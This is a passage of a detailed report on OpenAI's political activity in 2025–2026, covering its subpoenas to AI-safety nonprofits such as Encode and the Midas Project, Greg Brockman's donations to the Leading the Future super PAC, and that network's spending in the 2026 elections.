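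A federal floor would not give companies the uniformity they want, because a state could still add a requirement that no other state had. This matters less when state laws are similar, so OpenAI's own strategy of reverse federalism would weaken the case for preemption if it succeeded.

LawAI was between the two camps. It thought Congress should reject the June draft as written, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step". On this view, preemption should be as broad as the federal rules themselves, so a law about catastrophic risk, for example, need not override a state's rules on training data.

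Dario Amodei made a related argument against the moratorium in a June 2025 New York Times essay. He called a ten-year ban "too blunt" because AI could transform the world within a few years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed instead that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and he accepted that such a standard could then supersede state laws.

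## The subpoenas to Encode and other advocacy groups

In August 2025, the month of Lehane's letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who were campaigning for SB 53. Encode had helped draft the bill. OpenAI's lawyers wanted records about Elon Musk, Encode's donors and the bill. The company called this routine fact-finding for its lawsuit with Musk, while Calvin called it intimidation. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits, all of which had criticized its plan to restructure as a for-profit business.

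### The Musk lawsuit and OpenAI's suspicions

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in Northern California in August 2024. He alleged that the company had put business interests ahead of its founding commitment to benefit humanity (Fortune, 2025). Musk had put about $45 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he also asked the court to block its conversion into a for-profit company. The judge refused in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but the rest of the case continued.

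In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer, and the company called it a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising. On 9 April, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment (OpenAI, 2025), and in August a judge let them go ahead. That month OpenAI also told the court that Musk had tried to bring Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, into the bid. Zuckerberg did not join, according to Malay Mail (2025), but Musk's approach to him explains why subpoenas to AI safety groups mention Meta.

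The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to look for people who were helping Musk. If he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, their records might have helped prove harassment. OpenAI also suspected other rivals. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said it wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

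OpenAI publicly provided little evidence for these suspicions. It suspected Musk was connected to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a group opposed to the restructuring, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind that company told the San Francisco Standard they had named it after the street, once called Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. Encode and the other groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

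### Encode and Calvin

Encode had filed an amicus brief in the lawsuit, which is a way for someone outside a case to offer the court arguments or information. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments and discussed whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Encode had also criticised the restructuring outside court and joined open letters about it.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dates the two subpoenas to early August. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Calvin was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Kwon later wrote that OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone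 had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

Kwon published the list of demands himself in October, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed it. The list refers to "Your or ENCODE's" activities, which suggests that it comes from the subpoena addressed to Calvin. It contains nine requests:

| No. | Documents OpenAI wanted | Limit on the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any role in the "formation of ENCODE" | Musk and his associates |
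| 2 | Records of involvement in Calvin's or Encode's "activities, advocacy, lobbying, public statements, or policy positions" on OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Meta and Zuckerberg |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, FLI, Meta and Zuckerberg |
| 4 | Records of donations, loans or investments, direct or indirect | Musk and his associates |
| 5 | Documents showing "all of ENCODE's funding sources", with names, amounts and dates | None |
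| 6 | Everything about "the governance or organizational structure of OpenAI" and possible changes to it | None |
| 7 | Everything about "SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any role Musk had in Encode's work on it | None |
| 8 | Records of involvement in an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring | Musk and his associates |
| 9 | Everything about the February 2025 letter of intent and other bids for OpenAI | Bids for OpenAI or its assets |

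Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The list does not mention any of these people, but the demand for everything about SB 53 would have covered any messages he exchanged with them about the bill.

Encode's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal objection saying the group would not hand over documents and that Musk did not fund it. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied. The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September, but it described only the questions about Musk and Zuckerberg, which Calvin said were easy to answer because no such documents existed.

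Calvin kept quiet about the demand for SB 53 documents until Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted the debate to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Lehane's statement on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill gave Calvin another reason to speak. He published his account on X on 10 October, and Kwon answered the same day.

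### The Midas Project

The Midas Project is a watchdog group with one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, who lives in Oklahoma. It and the Tech Oversight Project had released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory into a large business. The Midas Project had also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, that asked OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring.

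On the evening of 19 August, a man from Smoking Gun Investigations knocked on Johnston's door with legal papers. Johnston was away in California and eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the group.

OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the Midas Project, when, and how much they had given. It also demanded all documents about its own governance, possible changes to its structure, and potential investments in it by for-profit companies. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former staff, so full compliance would have revealed those sources to the company they had criticised.

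Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He pointed out that the group's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it".

### The other recipients

Field counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October 2025. The five besides Encode and the Midas Project were:

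- **Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).** OpenAI reportedly demanded all its documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have prevented the for-profit conversion. It also asked about LASST's funders and OpenAI's governance.
- **Ekō,** a campaign group that had petitioned against the restructuring. OpenAI asked for its funders and for all its documents about the company's governance.
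- **The San Francisco Foundation,** a charity that wanted the state to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. OpenAI asked about its relationship with Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, and for everything it had on OpenAI's structure and governance.
- **FLI,** a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, received a personal subpoena in August and the institute received its own on 2 October. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, described the demands as "quite broad", like those sent to Encode.
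- **CANI,** which OpenAI suspected of having ties to Musk.

The San Francisco Foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Its chief impact officer, Judith Bell, thought the company was trying to find out what the foundation planned to do about the restructuring.

### Kwon's defence

Kwon argued that Encode had sided with Musk, had not fully disclosed its funding and could therefore expect questions about who was behind it. He called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation" and noted that it was not an accusation of wrongdoing. In a later post, he said that other groups, some of them newly formed, had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they had coordinated with Musk.

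Michael Page disputed that the subpoenas were "routine". Page is a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later worked with several of the recipients on an open letter against the restructuring. He wrote that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a lawsuit, and that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for doing so. Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief in the case, while LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not.

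The brief matters less to OpenAI's legal position than either man implied. Rule 45 doesn't require the recipient of a subpoena to have taken sides in the case, so Kwon's defence depends on what OpenAI asked for.

#### The demands about Musk

Kwon's defence is strongest for the requests about Musk's role in founding Encode, his donations to it and his involvement in its campaigns. Proof that Musk had secretly organised OpenAI's critics could have supported the harassment claim. Calvin conceded that if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith". Even thezvi, who harshly criticised the subpoena as a whole, did not object to the request about Musk's donations.

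James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the suspected links were so speculative.

The request about bids for OpenAI was also connected to the case, since the company had complained about Musk's $97.4 billion takeover offer. But a policy group with three full-time employees was unlikely to hold any documents about it that Musk did not have himself.

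#### The donors and OpenAI's governance

OpenAI had already asked separately for anything Musk had given "directly or indirectly", which would cover money he had passed through someone else. The request for a full list of donors would therefore mainly have revealed donors who had no connection with him. O'Leary's interest in people who owned shares in other competitors does not justify the broader request, because OpenAI was suing Musk and not those investors. As Page put it, nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

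Page also wrote that Encode had included funding information in its brief, while Kwon said the group had not fully disclosed its funding. Both could be right, because a brief can disclose who paid for it without listing all of the organisation's funders.

OpenAI's governance was central to Musk's lawsuit, so the request on that subject had some relevance. But the company already had its own records. It didn't have its critics' private discussions, which would have been useful outside the lawsuit because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were then deciding whether to approve the restructuring. Johnston thought OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork during those weeks. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but the lawsuit could also explain it, since both sides were gathering evidence that summer.

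#### The demands about legislation

Kwon's explanation is weakest for SB 53. He said that asking for "all" documents is standard, that the two sides' lawyers then negotiate a narrower request, and that critics were ignoring the many references to Musk elsewhere in the subpoena. Lawyers do often begin with broad demands. But in this request Musk appears only after the word "including", so his involvement was one example of what OpenAI wanted. If the company had cared only about Musk, it could have asked just for records of his role in Encode's work on the bill. And if Calvin is right that OpenAI did not answer Encode's objection, its lawyers passed up the chance to narrow the request.

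Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53". He meant this as a defence, but it shows that OpenAI also wanted to know who was backing a bill that would regulate it, even though the validity of Musk's claims did not depend on who supported SB 53.

The demands on LASST were similar. AB 501 was somewhat relevant to the lawsuit because it might have blocked the restructuring that Musk was suing to stop. SB 1047, vetoed nearly a year earlier, had no obvious bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk or whether he had harassed the company.

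Kwon was right that the Midas Project's subpoena did not mention SB 53. Encode and LASST are the only recipients known to have been asked about particular bills, while nearly every subpoena whose contents are known mentions OpenAI's governance. This suggests that OpenAI was mainly concerned with opposition to its restructuring, and that the recipients' support for AI regulation was not why it chose them. But if the subpoenas had been only about Musk, as the consistency explanation predicts, OpenAI would not have needed Encode's and LASST's files on safety bills.

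The First Amendment also gives political groups some protection against such demands. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), which thezvi cites, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party seeking a ballot campaign's private internal messages must show that they are highly relevant to the case and unavailable elsewhere. OpenAI would have struggled to show this for Encode's internal discussions of SB 53. However, the ruling covered messages among a campaign's core organisers, so it might not have protected Calvin's emails to legislators.

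### What the court said and what OpenAI obtained

A magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI to seek documents about Musk's bid and his past plans for the company. In August 2025, the court said it was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Musk's lawyers had complained that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" (pretrial evidence gathering) was irrelevant to that phase of the case. On 29 August, the magistrate judge ruled that further discovery about the bid, including any role Meta and Zuckerberg played, would have to wait, according to Koenig (2025), *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

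Calvin cited the judge's criticism in support of his account, and thezvi wrote that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going too far. The criticism shows that the court found OpenAI's demands for evidence excessive in at least one part of the case, but it concerned the takeover bid, not whether OpenAI could ask Encode about SB 53. Calvin's claim that the company had "no legal right" to the documents is a reasonable reading of the law, but no judge is known to have ruled on it.

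OpenAI obtained no documents from Encode. Kwon wrote that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests. He described the lawyers' exchanges as civil, which seems to conflict with Calvin's statement that OpenAI never replied, unless Kwon meant conversations before the objection. He added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." When Johnston spoke to Field, he had also avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted from the Midas Project.

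When a recipient refuses to comply with a subpoena, the party that sent it can ask a judge to order compliance. OpenAI does not appear to have done this with Encode, though Kwon said that most of the company's questions remained unanswered. OpenAI would probably have tried harder to get the documents if it had considered them important to its defence. Its failure to pursue them is weaker evidence of a plan to intimidate, since lawyers who ask for too much in ordinary cases also drop requests that are not worth pursuing.

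Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit gave their opening statements to a jury on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026), more than six months after Kwon had declared discovery closed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to dismiss Musk's accusation that OpenAI broke a promise to operate as a charitable trust, although she considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

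### The cost to the recipients

Grimmelmann said that searching the recipients' records and answering in detail would be expensive, and that asking a judge to cancel the subpoenas would cost just as much. He thought such broad requests might be appropriate in a lawsuit between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

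Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Johnston called this "another way of constraining speech", because a group without insurance takes a greater financial risk each time it criticises a wealthy company.

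These are the recipients' own accounts, but they are specific and plausible, and Kwon did not dispute the costs. They show that the subpoenas burdened OpenAI's critics, but not that the company intended this. The subpoenas also do not seem to have changed the outcome for SB 53, which Newsom signed while Encode was still campaigning for it.

### Criticism from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas on the day Calvin published his account. Writing in a personal capacity and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said they did not seem great. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with information that was already public. Setting aside his opinion of SB 53, he said the company had many productive ways to engage with such a bill.

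Achiam compared the episode to the dispute over the exit agreements that Daniel Kokotajlo exposed in 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had recognised and corrected that mistake. He concluded that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy", and warned that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas. Richard Ngo, another former researcher, thought the criticism had gone too far and called the phrase "scorched earth" extremely hyperbolic.

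That phrase came from Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases. But Lee also offered a more innocent explanation than Calvin's, that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This would explain why the demands were so broad and why Adler had the impression that most staff were unaware of them.

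That explanation does not account for Kwon's response. He published the full list of requests as evidence that the company had acted properly, and after critics pointed to the one about SB 53, he defended its wording. He could have blamed the lawyers and withdrawn that request, much as OpenAI had backed down over the exit agreements.

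## Brockman's money and the super PAC Leading the Future

On 12 September 2025, about a month after OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), a new super PAC that wanted a single federal AI law instead of differing state laws. Critics attribute the donation to OpenAI, while the company says it was the couple's private business. Campaign finance filings can show whose money it was, but other evidence is needed to tell whether Brockman was also carrying out company policy, including what OpenAI officials did when LTF began and how closely LTF's positions followed OpenAI's.

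### The donors

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), a filing with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.1 million in contributions between August and December 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the filing divides that sum equally between the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. OpenAI appears in the filing only as Greg Brockman's employer.

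Andreessen and Horowitz gave LTF another $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that this was all LTF raised in the first quarter. Their firm has also invested in OpenAI.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | LTF | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
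| Greg Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | LTF | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| The Brockmans | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz's founders | LTF | $25 million | 11 February 2026 |
| The Brockmans | LTF | $25 million | Pledged for early 2026 but not given |

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million. In February 2026, the group told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but Stan reported that it had not come by the end of June. That month, Brockman told only OpenAI's staff, in a Slack message, that no more money was coming. The Times first reported the news on 30 September.

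In April 2026, LTF announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but in their filings the network's super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million by late November, according to Citation Needed. The announced figure may have included pledges, such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, or undisclosed gifts to the affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, received its Brockman money on the same day as LTF, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. The gift made up nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025 (News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) attributes the whole gift to Greg Brockman, while Gizmodo's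 *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* attributes half to him and half to his wife.

Before that September, Brockman's largest federal donation was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. He became one of the country's biggest donors in a single day, while the federal government was deciding how to regulate OpenAI's main product. No other OpenAI executive did anything similar. Gizmodo found that Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democratic committees, although he had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election. More of OpenAI's leaders would probably have taken part if they had organised a joint effort to buy political influence through personal gifts.

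### What the group wanted and whom it backed

Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto and Republican strategist Zac Moffatt lead LTF. They copied the approach of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards friendly candidates in both parties and attacks a few opponents. Vlasto also works for Fairshake. In its launch press release, LTF promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push*).

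The group supports some regulation. In *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted members of Congress who would advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". It objects to rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any safety requirement or very few. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, LTF and its main rival, Public First, both support some guardrails and differ most over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws.

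Build American AI made the case for preemption to the public. LTF gave it $500,000 in October 2025, and that year the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, according to Transformer. Build American AI later ran social media advertisements urging Congress to pass a national standard instead of leaving AI rules to the states. In June 2026, after the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous X accounts on its side of the debate, the group admitted that an outside vendor had run them.

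LTF passes most of its money to affiliated super PACs. Think Big spends on Democratic contests and American Mission on Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, appeared late in the 2026 campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million spent on 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent, about $8.2 million, opposed Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

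The Leading the Future network spent much more on supporting its preferred candidates than on opposing supporters of regulation. It backed Andy Barr, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky who wanted Congress to block state AI rules, and Julia Letlow, a Republican Senate candidate in Louisiana who opposed "heavy-handed" regulation. It also spent more than $1 million each on several Democrats, including Ritchie Torres of New York. This pattern fits regulatory capture better than it fits a simple campaign against regulation, because a donor who wants to help write the rules needs allies in whichever party wins.

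Voters often would not have guessed what the money was for. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 in a Texas Republican primary on an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but not AI regulation.

The firms the super PACs paid are also hard to identify. According to Birnbaum (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies. The complaint concerns where the money went and does not suggest that OpenAI was a hidden donor.

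### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, LTF named Bores, then running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Vlasto and Moffatt called the RAISE Act a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, according to Newsio (2025).

The group's best-known advertisement was about immigration. Bores had called for abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. He had also worked for Palantir, a data company with an ICE contract. Think Big told voters that "ICE is powered by Bores's tech" and that he should never be in Congress, according to Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*. Think Big spent $326,000 on this advertisement and nearly $120,000 on an earlier one, according to a news report copied on Longterm Wiki.

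Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in 2014, and by the time he left in 2019 he was one of a few people leading its federal government work. He told City & State New York (2026) that he had worked on contracts with other agencies but never on the one with ICE. His campaign sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop making "false and defamatory statements". Vlasto did not back down, and accused Bores of hypocrisy and of promoting legislation that would "hand AI oversight to Albany" (City & State New York, 2026). LTF clearly did not object to Palantir's work itself, since its own supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

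By June, Think Big was telling voters that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. In one commercial break during a televised debate, three of the five ads were about him, and two of those were favourable (Fortune (2026)).

Three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what LTF's network spent against him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). One of the largest supporters was Public First, the network set up to counter LTF. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all the year's primaries.

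Bores came second on 23 June. Micah Lasher, another State Assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote, and he had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Bores, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, lost to Lasher, who also supported it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It is unclear whether LTF's spending caused Bores' defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted strong AI laws and had reason to describe the attack as a failure, but LTF did not claim credit either. Vlasto said only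 that the group would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought the campaign was partly a warning to other politicians. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said LTF wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Such a warning could work even if the winner shared Bores's views, because a state legislator with no national profile might still want to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising. But legislators could also have noticed that a rival network spent even more defending Bores.

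#### Anthropic's rival funding

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic put money directly into the fight that Rogelberg's headline describes as between the two companies. OpenAI had made no donation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy (WYSU (2026)). By October, Anthropic had given at least $40 million, according to Rozen.

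Sledge reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Such a condition has limited practical effect, because a group can use the restricted gift to pay for its other work and spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

Anthropic was therefore more directly involved in political funding as a company than OpenAI. It announced its donation and gave its reasons, so it is clear that the spending reflected its policy. Brockman's gifts are harder to interpret because OpenAI disowned them.

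### The November 2026 results

News reports on the midterm elections often combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, put the total for both industries at $250 million. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the next morning. White (2026) later reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto industry spent about $170 million of the total. Its worst defeat was in Ohio, where it spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. That race accounts for most of the $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side, so we can learn little about LTF from the combined result.

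AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total includes both Leading the Future and Public First, which often had opposing goals.

LTF's affiliates spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, including in her primary runoff. That was the most LTF spent on any candidate in a competitive general election. About $2.5 million of it came from Building the Future, which spent on no other candidate, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

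Republicans backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, also lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. The group is not one of the four super PACs in Leading the Future's network, and neither OpenAI nor Brockman is among its known donors.

Public First's results were mixed too, so the results do not suggest that voters simply chose the side that wanted stricter AI laws. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary, and he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel.

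LTF largely avoided close contests. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races while its network held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan reported that its general election spending reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and that it finished with just over $20 million. Backing candidates who are sure to win does not change who sits in Congress, but it lets a group claim a high success rate and may earn the winners' goodwill.

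*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, so its candidates suffered from both a bad year for the party and anger about data centres, and there is no good way to separate the two effects. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

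### Whether the money was OpenAI's

Journalists have sometimes treated LTF as a branch of OpenAI. After the first primaries in March, Axios published a report headlined *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The headline shows why the connection became a problem for OpenAI, though it doesn't prove who controlled the group.

#### Evidence of separation

OpenAI said on 1 June 2026 that it had given nothing to super PACs, and the filings support this for LTF. The contributions LTF reported for 2025 and Andreessen and Horowitz's second gift account for all of the roughly $75 million donated to the main super PAC, and none of it came from OpenAI.

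The public cannot check Build American AI in the same way. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" the nonprofit. For the Brockmans, this is true only of direct gifts. Less than a month after the couple donated to LTF, it sent Build American AI $500,000. At the time, half of the money LTF had raised came from them.

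OpenAI says Brockman made his gift "in a personal capacity," which is legally correct but does not reveal his reasons. The president of an AI company who pays to influence AI regulation probably has the company's interests in mind, whether or not anyone there asked him to.

Events in the spring of 2026 give better support to OpenAI's claim that it did not direct LTF. OpenAI was then promoting the RAISE Act as a model for other laws, while Think Big was still running ads against the act's sponsor, Bores. If OpenAI had controlled the network, it would have had good reason to stop the ads. Lehane told one reporter that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", and Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Both men said this after the group had become an embarrassment, but OpenAI's support for the act did conflict with the ads against Bores.

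#### Evidence of connection

Lehane was one of several people who advised on the creation of Leading the Future, its partisan affiliates and Build American AI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and was not currently involved. Lehane has said that he advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way".

Lehane's role is the best evidence against a complete separation between OpenAI and LTF. OpenAI said in its June statement that employees may advise political groups in their personal capacities, but did not mention that Lehane, who is responsible for its relations with governments, had helped to plan LTF. Advising on how the AI industry should organise politically is very close to his job. Still, his early advice does not show that he later chose LTF's targets.

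Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead LTF. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when asked, but it remains unconfirmed and adds little to what OpenAI has admitted.

Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, made the most direct claim that OpenAI was a funder. In a text message on 3 May, he told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Hunt replied that OpenAI had never funded LTF or any affiliate and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions.

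Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, which would reconcile his first message with the filings and with both denials. It would also mean that a senior person in the network saw no practical difference between the company and its president. His remark about funders having a say is harder to reconcile with Hunt's account, since Leamer ran one of the groups and had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence, though he did not describe any decision that OpenAI had affected.

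OpenAI's and LTF's policies also overlapped strongly when the network began, since both asked for federal preemption in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, although Altman's public remarks supported only a single federal approach in general terms. In September 2025, the company's policy and the group's were nearly the same, so Brockman did not have to choose between them.

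The $25 million from Brockman, OpenAI's president, did more than express his own opinions. It paid for a quarter to a third of a campaign that OpenAI's chief political strategist had helped plan and that initially sought what the company was seeking. But the money was not corporate spending, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI told LTF what to do.

### The change in the spring of 2026

LTF and Build American AI softened their positions at about the same time as OpenAI. On 28 May, soon after OpenAI endorsed the Illinois safety bill SB 315, Build American AI said it supported the bill but criticised the requirement for independent audits, which it thought might become "politicized or ineffective". LTF then endorsed the RAISE Act, which it had cited six months earlier as a reason to defeat Bores.

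The timing might mean that the network followed OpenAI, or at least wanted to keep Brockman's support while his second $25 million was outstanding. Andreessen Horowitz did not make the same shift. Another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both laws, so LTF was departing from its largest funder's position.

But the network gave up little by endorsing the bills, since the RAISE Act was already law and the Illinois legislature had already passed SB 315. LTF's leaders also had their own reasons to look more moderate, because public hostility to AI was growing. They continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation, and they spent most of their budget on candidates rather than on statements about bills. If OpenAI did influence the network that spring, it mainly affected the network's public statements.

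### Brockman's views and the voluntary agreement

In a 2025 post on X, Brockman wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation. It means being thoughtful." His earlier record partly supports this, since in 2023 he joined Altman and Sutskever in proposing international inspections and limits on the release of dangerous future systems. But his largest political donations went to a group that campaigned against only one candidate, the sponsor of a frontier safety law. Brockman never explained publicly which regulations he considered thoughtful, and his spokesperson declined to discuss the donations with Rozen.

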